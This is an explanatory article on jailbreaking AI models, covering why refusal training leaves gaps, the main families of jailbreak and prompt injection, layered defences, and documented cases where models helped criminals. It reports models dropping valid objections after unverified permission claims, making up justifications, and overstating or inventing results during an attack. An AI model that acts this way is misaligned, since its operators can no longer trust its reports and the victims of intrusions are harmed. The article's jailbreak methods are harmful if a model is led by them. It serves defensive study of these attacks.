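# Jailbreaking of AI models to reveal personal data or assist harm, and the safeguards against it

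## What a jailbreak is and what there is to protect

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to get past its safeguards, which are any measures that keep it from producing harmful output or disclosing what it should not. The models discussed here are foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The two most important risks are that a jailbroken model may disclose personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person such as a home address or phone number, and that it may help someone do harm, such as by assisting with a cyberattack. Both are possible because of how developers build these models and how software feeds them input.

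### Where the knowledge and the refusals come from

Developers build a model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they run an enormous amount of text through it and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it gets good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. Companies tend to disclose little about the text they use, so the clearest view comes from a model whose makers published everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, down to the individual datasets. The pretraining mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of billions of web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.9% from code on GitHub.

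At that scale the cleaning has to be automatic. The team began with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, adult content, length, repetition and language reduced these to about 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team also checked the PDFs for personal data and removed 4.9% of them, judging each by whether its type of document was meant for the public. It kept a conference paper that named its author and their employer, for example, but removed a bank statement with the same two facts. The main filters for web pages targeted quality and duplication, not personal data. A model trained this way has therefore almost certainly processed many names and addresses, along with chemistry lessons and descriptions of software flaws. It stores some of that text in a form it can later reproduce, which researchers call memorisation.

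A freshly pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline them. It learns to do both in the second stage of training, called post-training. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes the two usual steps of this stage. Instruction tuning trains the model to follow diverse instructions. In preference tuning, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and the training rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer. Post-training also includes refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests.

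Refusal training is a small part of a model's training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused most of the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million training examples followed by 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers. One safety dataset in that mix accounts for 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs. For the larger Olmo model, pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine. Models can learn a good deal from little data, so these figures don't prove that refusals are weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, cites researchers who tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. But post-training builds on the general knowledge from pretraining and mostly leaves it in place. Refusal training changes how the model responds to requests for that knowledge, and a jailbreak is an attempt to find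 a form of the request that the training did not cover.

### One stream of text

Someone typing into a chatbot supplies only part of what the model receives. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, describes the input as a list of messages, each labeled by source: the system (OpenAI itself), the developer of the application, the user, the assistant (the model's own earlier replies) or a tool, such as a web search. Standing instructions from the company or the developer, commonly called the system prompt, usually come first, and the user may never see them. When the model calls a tool, the software appends the result to the conversation and runs the model again. Uploaded files and retrieved emails are also added to the list. The software then turns the whole list into one sequence of tokens.

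The labels are supposed to settle conflicts between instructions. In the October 2025 version of the document, OpenAI's fixed rules have the highest authority, followed by system, developer and user messages, in that order. Quoted text and tool results have no authority by default, so the model should treat a command on a web page as information about the page. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match this intended behaviour.

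Nothing in how a language model works enforces the ranking either. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares language models with databases. Attackers used to type commands into web forms, and databases would run them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the data apart, so that the database can never execute what a visitor typed. A language model has no equivalent. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them, so David C thinks the problem may never have a complete fix. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares the problem to an older one in the telephone network, which once carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so that people could operate it by whistling.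 AT&T ended that in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel.

Models get special markers showing where each speaker's turn begins, but *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) found that they often learn less reliable ways to tell speakers apart.

Whether a model refuses also depends on the same stream of text that contains the request, so anything the user writes around the request can change the result.

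### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

Suppose a library trains its chatbot never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A reader asks who the murderer is, and the chatbot politely refuses. The reader then asks for a short comic scene in which two characters argue about the book, and the chatbot includes the murderer's name in the dialogue. The reader got the answer by asking in a form the training didn't cover, without breaking into the library's computers or changing the model's weights.

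If the trick works only for that novel and perhaps a couple of others, it is a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one specific behaviour or a few. If it works for nearly every novel, it is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a whole area. Testers define "most" differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, requires an attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) above 75% in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, gives no figure but describes a technique that works across many requests, possibly in unrelated domains. Two developers who each report "no universal jailbreak found" may therefore have passed quite different tests.

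Anthropic, the developer of Claude, adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak. Like other developers, it uses classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that label requests or answers as allowed or blocked. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets them to block some probably harmless requests, called the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. This causes more false positives, meaning harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. A minor jailbreak gets a user past the block only for requests within the safety margin. Anthropic has an interest in this category, because it placed every jailbreak of its Fable 5 model reported up to that point in it. The distinction is still useful, because the headline "researchers jailbreak model" can be true even when an ordinary chatbot would have answered the request anyway.

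A jailbreak's breadth matters most when the harm takes many steps. Someone planning a complicated attack needs a long run of useful answers, and a narrow jailbreak will probably supply only one or two. With personal data, a jailbreak that unlocks a single answer may do the full damage, because one home address can be all a stalker wants.

People use the word "jailbreak" for several related problems that have different remedies. One is prompt injection, in which a model acts against its user's interest by following instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page or email. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter is the user and the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is working against the safeguards. The two can overlap, since hidden text may also contain a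 jailbreak.

Anyone can download, run and retrain the parameters of an open-weight model, though its training data usually stays private (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). Someone with a copy can also train the model to stop refusing, and then needs no clever prompt. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers cannot recall such a model after release, and people can run it where nobody is monitoring.

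Sometimes a reported jailbreak bypasses no safeguard, because the product reveals the same information in reply to a plain request. In that case, its maker either never thought of the problem or chose not to guard against it. Anthropic, for example, does not try to stop Claude from revealing its system prompt, because the company publishes those prompts itself. Anyone assessing a reported jailbreak should first check how the product responds to a plain request.

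### Who tries it, and for what

A model can reveal personal data that it has memorised, found through a search tool, or read in a connected mailbox or folder. The person the data concerns is often absent from the conversation and may never learn of the disclosure.

Help with harm is harder to define because much of the relevant knowledge is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, a company that wants to repair its software and a gang that wants to break into it both start by looking for flaws. The important question is how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools they already have. This difference is called uplift, and it is difficult to measure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop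 biological or chemical weapons.

People try to jailbreak models for different reasons. Many are curious, or annoyed that a model has refused something ordinary. Criminals want working tools or someone's personal details. The same report describes criminal groups and state-linked attackers actively using general-purpose AI in their operations, but this does not necessarily involve jailbreaking, since much criminal work consists of requests that look innocent individually. Some researchers do red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses, and others work independently and report what they find.

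Legitimate and malicious users can be impossible to tell apart from the text alone. Anthropic notes that in security testing, the legitimate and harmful versions of a task may consist of the same actions and differ in who is doing the work and with whose permission. A safeguard that checks only prompts does not have that information.

### Layers of defence

No single measure is reliable enough alone, so developers stack several, an approach they call defence in depth. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes it as a way to limit the damage when one safeguard fails. In roughly the order in which they come into play, the layers are:

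1. Developers filter the training data, so that the model never learns some of what it should not reproduce.
2. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests.
3. Classifiers screen requests and answers, sometimes with the help of probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text.
4. Limits on reach restrict which files, accounts and tools the model can use.
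5. Access rules determine who may use which model, and with which safeguards switched on.
6. Monitoring looks through past traffic for patterns of misuse that no single request would show.
7. A reporting channel lets outsiders describe a jailbreak, and staff then confirm it and repair the weakness.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains the reasoning behind one such stack. The company aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch the remainder through monitoring, for which it began keeping customer data for 30 days. That retention itself reduces customers' privacy. Stacking also helps only to the extent that the layers fail on different requests, since a single disguise can get a request past both the model and the classifier.

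Limits on what a model can access or do hold even when every model involved misjudges the text. A model with no connection to a payroll system cannot leak salaries from it, however clever the prompt. David C recommends that designers prioritize these limits over attempts to keep malicious text out. Open-weight models come with only the protections from data filtering and refusal training, so whoever runs one has to add any other safeguards, including limits on access.

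### From persona prompts to an export order

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and users soon found that they could get past its refusals by having it play a character with no rules. The best-known persona prompt, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, was universal by CNAS's definition because people could attach it to almost any request. Over the next three years, developers responded with better refusal training, classifiers, payments for outsiders who reported weaknesses, and testing before release by government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. These measures had made a real difference by January 2026, when Anthropic reported that more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming against one of its defences had produced no universal jailbreak, though testers still found narrower ones. The advantage then shifted back towards attackers. In February the UK institute published an automated method that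 worked against closed models, and in April its testers needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In June 2026, after a reported jailbreak of Fable 5, the US government used export controls to restrict an AI model for the first time, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone until 1 July.

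## The main kinds of jailbreak and why they work

People had been sharing persona prompts, and developers had been patching them, for months before researchers offered a systematic explanation of why the prompts worked. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and researchers still use both terms.

### Why refusal training leaves gaps

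Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but a jailbreak makes them conflict, so that refusing would mean ignoring an instruction or breaking off a text in an unlikely place. The library chatbot gave away the murderer in a comic scene because its training had rewarded it for writing scenes on request as well as for keeping the ending secret.

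Mismatched generalisation happens when a model learns languages and formats in pretraining that its much smaller set of safety examples doesn't include. If the library's chatbot learned Welsh from the web but its refusal training was only in English, it might answer a question in Welsh that it would refuse in English.

To test the two ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, most of them based on one idea or the other. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused nearly every harmful request made plainly. But for each of 32 requests from the developers' own red-teaming, which safety training should have covered, at least one method got an answer from each model. On 317 new requests, at least one of the three strongest methods worked 96% of the time with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. The researchers couldn't see either company's training data, so they could confirm the causes only indirectly. As one check,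 they changed the detail that should matter if their explanation was right, and the altered methods mostly stopped working.

Both models are long obsolete, but later papers still use the explanation. The 2024 survey *From LLMs to MLLMs* applied it to models that also read images, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) restated both causes in terms of the domains of language that each stage of training covers.

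A model can look safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained versions of two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the originals, which had no safety training. They measured how far the two versions' predictions differed at each position in a harmful answer, and found most of the difference in the first few tokens. They then made the originals start their answers with a standard refusal phrase. The most effective phrase reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma.

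Qi and colleagues blame the training examples. People who write model answers don't normally begin to help with a crime and then stop, so the training data contains no examples of recovering from a harmful start. Training by reward doesn't fill the gap, because a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever writes a harmful passage that the training could penalise.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more basic reason. Language models tend to continue as they began. After the first few words of a refusal, even the original model would probably complete it, so training has little to correct. The paper proves that where the original model already gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient (how strongly its predictions at that position respond to small changes in the weights) is less than a constant times √(2ε).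 The closer the model is to certainty, the less it learns there. Measurements on two Llama models support a weaker version of the idea. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening and levelled off well above where it began, but far from certainty.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters associated with them receive training signals from many positions, while late tokens contribute only their own signals.

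Lyu and colleagues also correct the earlier account, which held that the problem was refusals being only a few words deep. In their tests, a model could turn to harmful content even after a long stretch of refusal, so deeper refusals aren't enough and the model needs to be able to recover at any point in the answer. Researchers still treat shallow training as the normal condition. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026), for example, assumes this and has the model write an explicit assessment before it decides whether to answer. Most of the direct measurements come from small open models because outsiders can't inspect closed ones, so it is unclear how shallow the training of the leading closed models now is.

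### Detecting harm without refusing

A model's internal activity can mark a request as harmful without leading to a refusal. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the activity produced by 300 harmful prompts with that produced by 300 harmless ones. The average difference gives a direction in the model's internal space, and a new prompt can score high or low along it. When measured at the end of the user's request, the direction tracks whether the model registers harm, and when measured just before the answer begins, it tracks whether the model is about to refuse.

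The researchers then examined three types of successful jailbreak. With role-play, the harm signal stayed on and the refusal signal dropped. When software reworded the request, the harm signal dropped but the refusal signal stayed on. When the request was disguised as computer code, both signals dropped, and the prompt looked much like a harmless one. The role-play result fits competing objectives, and the code result fits mismatched generalisation. The rewording result is harder to explain, because the model answered despite the refusal signal.

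In all three cases the harm signal came back while the model was writing its answer, strongly for role-play and rewording and more weakly for code. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise found that a model's internal signs of harm become easier to read as a harmful answer goes on. These findings are a good reason to keep checking for harm during the answer instead of deciding once at the start. Chua and colleagues also trained two small models so that the harm and refusal signals rose together, and the average attack success rate fell by more than three quarters. This suggests that the gap between the two signals is part of why the attacks work.

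### The published families

Researchers have published dozens of named jailbreak methods. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, sorted 34 of them by mechanism and found that most need only the public chat window or programming interface. Sorting by mechanism helps defenders because methods that exploit the same weakness often have the same remedy. It also reveals uneven coverage that averages can hide. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, warned in February 2026 that the automated judges that grade test answers can do well on average but still have blind spots for particular families of jailbreak.

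Role-play and fiction rely on competing objectives. Writing in character is an ordinary task, and the harmful material comes as part of the story. A filter that looks for hostile intent may miss these attacks because they resemble requests from novelists or gamers, while blocking the whole genre stops a great deal of harmless work. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in Wei and colleagues' tests, but it also refused a harmless request framed in the same way, and other methods still got past it. Classifiers that check the answer are a better remedy because they can assess whether the text would help someone do harm, whichever character is speaking. Probes should also work fairly well here, since the model's internal signal of harm stays active during role-play.

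Claims of authority or permission exploit the model's helpfulness and its inability to check anything outside the conversation. Someone says they own the system, or that their employer has approved the work. A defender may miss the deception because a genuine professional would write the same thing. Training can help a little. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's full account of its tests, recommend teaching models that a user's message can't switch off safety behaviour or authorise restricted content. But if the content has legitimate uses, a model that ignores all such claims will turn away people who are telling the truth. Access control is the layer that addresses the problem directly, because a company verifies who someone is before the conversation starts.

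Disguise means putting a request in an encoding, a rare language or an image. It relies on mismatched generalisation, and it can also defeat the classifier, which is smaller than the main model and may not be able to read everything the main model can. Wei and colleagues concluded in 2023 that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the same weakness in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Filters can decode common encodings and extract text from images before classifying them. Timm and colleagues also recommend monitoring the model's reasoning, which may reveal what it is doing even when the visible answer is unreadable. Probes offer some protection, but they are probably less dependable here than against role-play, because the code disguise in Chua and colleagues' tests produced the weakest signal of the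 three.

Some attackers spread a request over several turns or tasks. Each part looks harmless, and a safeguard that checks messages one at a time never evaluates the full request. The model's tendency to stay consistent with the conversation so far probably makes this easier. In May 2026 the networking company Cisco tested 15 closed models and found that attacks over several turns succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The two tests also ranked the models differently, so a good single-prompt score is weak evidence of safety in longer conversations. An earlier Cisco test of open-weight models found multi-turn attacks two to ten times as successful as single prompts, according to IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025). Cisco sells AI security tools,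 and success rates depend heavily on how hard the tester tries, so the gap between the two kinds of test is more informative than any single figure. Developers can counter these attacks with classifiers that read the conversation history and monitoring that links sessions.

Some jailbreaks use a long run of examples in which an assistant complies with requests it should refuse. Models usually continue a pattern after seeing several examples of it. This is useful for ordinary tasks, but it may also lead the model to comply with a harmful request. The request itself may be a small part of a very long input, and the examples can look like a real record of the conversation. Software that connects to a model often supplies the earlier messages, so a provider can't assume that the model wrote everything labeled as the assistant's words. Providers can address this by keeping their own record of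 who wrote each message. A classifier that judges the answer without seeing the examples also helps, because they can't influence its judgment.

Automated search can find jailbreaks that use any of the weaknesses above. A program changes a prompt, checks the response, keeps the changes that helped and tries again. Sometimes a second language model does the rewriting. The resulting prompt may not resemble any known attack, so a defender who blocks prompts by their wording will miss it. The search itself is easier to notice because it usually involves many failed attempts, which monitoring can detect and link to an account. Xu and colleagues point out that exposed diagnostic data, such as the probabilities a model assigns to words, makes the search more efficient, so a provider can make it harder by withholding that data. Neither monitoring nor withholding data helps with an open-weight model,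 because an attacker can run the search privately.

Xu and colleagues also found far fewer studies of defences than of attacks. They think this is partly because an attacker needs to find only one method that works.

### FAR.AI's checklist

These families are too broad to serve as a test plan. Timm and colleagues break jailbreaks down further into 67 building blocks, which they call primitives, and sort them by role. They collected most of them from research papers, public code and online forums. The right-hand column below lists the defences they recommend for each role.

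| Role | Number | What it does | What a defender should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request, for example inside a story or a document | Does the output classifier judge the content, whatever the format? |
| Augmentation | 21 | Adds pressure or context without carrying the request, for example a persona or a claim of authority | Can a user's text redefine the model's role or authorise restricted content? |
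| Transformation | 17 | Changes the form of the text, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image | Can the filters read everything that the model can read? |
| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a fixed message after the first answer | Do the filters take the earlier conversation into account? |

The taxonomy also lists where in the input each block can appear: the system prompt, the message history, the user's main message, tool definitions and results, and later turns. A company that screens only the user's main message does not check the others.

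FAR.AI adapted the published prompts instead of copying them, because it expected providers to have patched the exact wording of well-known attacks. The same mechanism can work in a differently worded prompt, so adding each reported prompt to a blocklist achieves little unless defenders also work out which weakness it used and test other prompts that use it.

A safeguard tested against only one technique may handle it well but fail when a second technique changes the conditions the safeguard relied on. Wei and colleagues found that combinations were the strongest fixed methods they tried, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together. There are also far too many combinations to test. Even with strict rules about which blocks could go together, FAR.AI counted more than 100 million variants and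 tried only 1,500 of them. Since developers can't train against every combination, they need layers of defense that still work when the form of the request is unfamiliar, such as checks on the content of the answer.

The checklist deliberately leaves out automated search, partly because of its cost, so a model that resists all 67 blocks may still be jailbroken by someone with the resources to keep trying.

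### What real attackers do

Attackers outside the laboratory seem to need much less ingenuity. In August 2026, Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of attackers' logs from AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The tools store these logs on the machine where they run. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had exposed them online by mistake.

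Cisco Talos found that most of the time the person just claimed to be allowed to do the work, and it found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. People said that they owned the equipment, or that the task was part of a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Some split risky work across sessions and files. Others wrote the claim of permission into the tool's saved memory so that it applied to every later session. Defenders therefore need to check stored instructions as well as messages.

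One operator was sending bulk email to test whether tens of millions of old addresses still worked. The model objected that many recipients had never signed up for the service named in the messages, and called the plan close to phishing. The operator then claimed that the addresses belonged to the service's former users. The model couldn't check this claim, but it accepted it, dropped its correct objection, and even made up an explanation for file names that pointed to other companies.

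In another case, someone asked for tools to test a home network's defences against floods of traffic. The model objected once it became clear that the person controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but it had already provided working software. After repeated refusals, a third person switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work.

The study has limits. Talos describes ten sets of cases but doesn't give the size of the whole collection, so readers can't calculate how often models complied. People who leave their logs exposed may also be less careful, and perhaps less inventive, than other criminals. In a case of large-scale password theft, Talos recovered the instruction files and the finished tools but no conversation, so it can't show how the model came to help. Some of the claims of permission may have been true, since one workspace listed the rules and payment rates of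 a real bug bounty.

The models did not always comply, and several times they asked for written authorisation or a link to the bounty programme. One operator's 64 sessions include a refusal to attack a live website, but in other sessions a brief claim of ownership was enough. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but acknowledged that models also have to support people who look for security flaws for a living.

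The logs show that a plain, unverified claim worked on widely used products in 2026, though they can't show which jailbreaks criminals in general use most. A company that tests only against unusual prompts could miss the easiest method.

### Whether stronger models resist better

Models that better understand what users are trying to do may resist some jailbreaks, but each new ability also gives safety training more to cover. In Wei and colleagues' tests, role-play attacks worked much better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4, which gives some support to researchers who expected jailbreaks to fade as this understanding improved. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from some encoded requests only because it couldn't decode them, and GPT-4 could.

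AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) said that more capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but that the large improvements came from companies investing in classifiers and targeted training. FAR.AI's July 2026 tests fit this view, since two flagship models resisted every attack while two others failed often. Davies also expects attacks to become more complex in response to these defenses.

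Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, have more opportunity to detect a disguised request. Timm and colleagues say that higher reasoning settings generally make models harder to jailbreak. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped smaller open models resist prompt injection and attempts to extract hidden information. But extra reasoning made the models less robust if attackers could see it. Attacks can also target the reasoning itself. *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026) reports that attacks designed for reasoning models succeeded almost every time against unprotected ones, and that a layered defence cut the success rate to 15% or lower on two models from 2025.

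The results are mixed partly because these studies measure different things. Extra reasoning should help most when the purpose of a request is hard to recognise. It helps much less when a user falsely claims permission, for example by saying they own a server, because the model can't verify that by reasoning.

A successful jailbreak is also more serious when the model is more capable. Older research found that jailbreaks made models worse at the task, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks and five benchmarks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, but the much stronger Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost only 7.7%. The researchers advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe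 to release.

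## Documented cases of models helping people do harm

Laboratory tests can show that a jailbroken model still works well, but not whether anyone would use it to hurt people. Evidence of that comes from police files, lawsuits, the model companies' own investigations and criminals' mistakes. *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), by the security company Check Point's research arm, notes that every operation it covered came to light because the attacker was careless or the model's provider was monitoring its customers, and that the victims' own defences caught none of them. Careful attackers, and those who run open-weight models on their own machines, are probably missing from the public record.

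### Extortion in the summer of 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) gives an early detailed account of a criminal using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. An agent is a model that can run commands and use tools, so it can carry out a task as well as explain it. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find vulnerable ones, gave advice during live break-ins, collected passwords and helped disguise malicious programs. It also analyzed the stolen files, including medical and financial records, to work out how much each victim could pay.

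The criminal got past Claude's refusal training by falsely claiming in the tool's standing instructions that the work was authorised security testing under official support contracts. The logs that Cisco Talos studied a year later contained similar claims of permission.

Anthropic investigated the operation, banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this kind of activity. Its figure of at least 17 organisations counts those "potentially" affected in one month, and it doesn't say how many paid. It puts the ransom demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in one passage, but says in another that some exceeded $500,000. The sample documents it published are simulations. The case is probably real and serious, but outsiders can't check its size.

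### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a more ambitious operation. A group that the company identified as Chinese and state-sponsored targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

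The group's software split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to many instances of Claude, so that each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed that they worked for real cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive tests. These methods worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems in mid-September. The company then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as it found them.

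Anthropic put the model's share at 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which peaked at several operations per second, far faster than a person could type. But it doesn't explain how it calculated the percentage, or whether it counted actions, hours or effort. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human for five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, the human share in those examples is about 3 to 5%, below the 10 to 20% that Anthropic gives for the whole campaign. The share is also a poor measure of who was in charge, because people chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, and decided which data to take.

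The main criticism was that nobody else could check Anthropic's account. Check Point Research points out that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise (technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders can look for in their own systems), and independent researchers disputed the disclosure for that reason. MITRE, a US nonprofit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, lists the campaign but attributes it more cautiously to an actor with a "likely China nexus". Its entry appears to rest on Anthropic's account, so it isn't independent confirmation.

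Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its results during the operation and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything, which must have used up some of the time they saved.

### The Mexican government breach

The best documented case of 2026 avoids much of that criticism because outsiders recovered the attacker's own records. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, someone broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of Claude Code. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the evidence while searching for traces hackers had left online. According to Check Point Research, the material included 1,088 prompts, which led the model to run 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. Claude helped write exploits, map the networks and gain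 higher levels of access. The attacker also ran stolen server data through OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and used its analysis to set new tasks for Claude.

According to Claims Journal (2026), the hacker claimed to be pursuing a bug bounty. When the instructions included deleting logs, Claude flagged this as suspicious and replied that legitimate testers need to document what they do. The hacker then stopped arguing and supplied a detailed plan of work. Claude mostly complied, though it still refused some later requests. The campaign continued even though Claude had correctly identified the warning signs. Anthropic confirmed the jailbreak, said that the hacker had probed Claude continuously until something worked, and banned the accounts.

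Several details remain in dispute:

- Check Point describes a single operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group.
- OpenAI said that its tools refused the hacker's attempts to break its rules. Gambit said that ChatGPT advised on moving through networks and on the risk of detection. Both could be true of different requests.
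- Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that its systems were affected.
- Gambit counted 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so these can't all belong to different living residents.

Gambit also published its research on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a commercial reason to dramatize the story. Even so, the recovered prompts and Anthropic's confirmation make this much stronger evidence than a provider's report alone.

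### Other intrusions in 2026

By September, Anthropic was reporting similar methods among many kinds of attacker. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which the company describes as its most notable cases, not typical misuse. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware and automatically rebuilt it when they did. In another, criminals suspected of ties to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole login tokens from more than 40 corporate customers of a software provider in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A third group, whose members included two Chinese undergraduates, targeted roughly 50 organisations.

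All the cyber cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. This finding is encouraging, but it depends on Anthropic's ability to detect misuse.

Google's researchers confirmed that an AI framework had built and run an attack that stole thousands of logins in under six hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026). Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, cites another case reported by Google in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, in which an attacker used AI to develop an exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026) reports that Australian police allege a Sydney man used ChatGPT to write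 code and guide him through a breach of court data.

### Lone attackers and armed groups

There is less evidence about violence, because investigators usually learn about the chatbot only after an attack. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which injured seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and fireworks. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity. Police didn't report a jailbreak, and he could probably have found the same information with a search engine.

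Timm and colleagues cite a CNN report on that case as an example of a lone attacker using AI. They also cite a 2026 BBC report by Lily Jamali about a Florida lawsuit alleging that OpenAI let ChatGPT "aid and abet" mass shooters. Even a complete chat log might not show whether an attack would have happened without the chatbot.

In May 2025, a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates, according to the German broadcaster DW. The model's known contribution was help with writing, which millions of people use it for every day.

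The most serious claims about an organised group concern Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in Nigeria. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy held 57 interviews with 27 former members. They described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and other chatbots to plan attacks, maintain weapons and build more powerful explosive devices. They said that the Islamic State group had trained commanders to get past the filters, and that both of Boko Haram's factions had set up AI units. ADF Magazine reports that commanders also asked AI how to cross the trenches that had stopped their attacks on military bases. It quotes Juelich's finding that users had got around "some safeguards".

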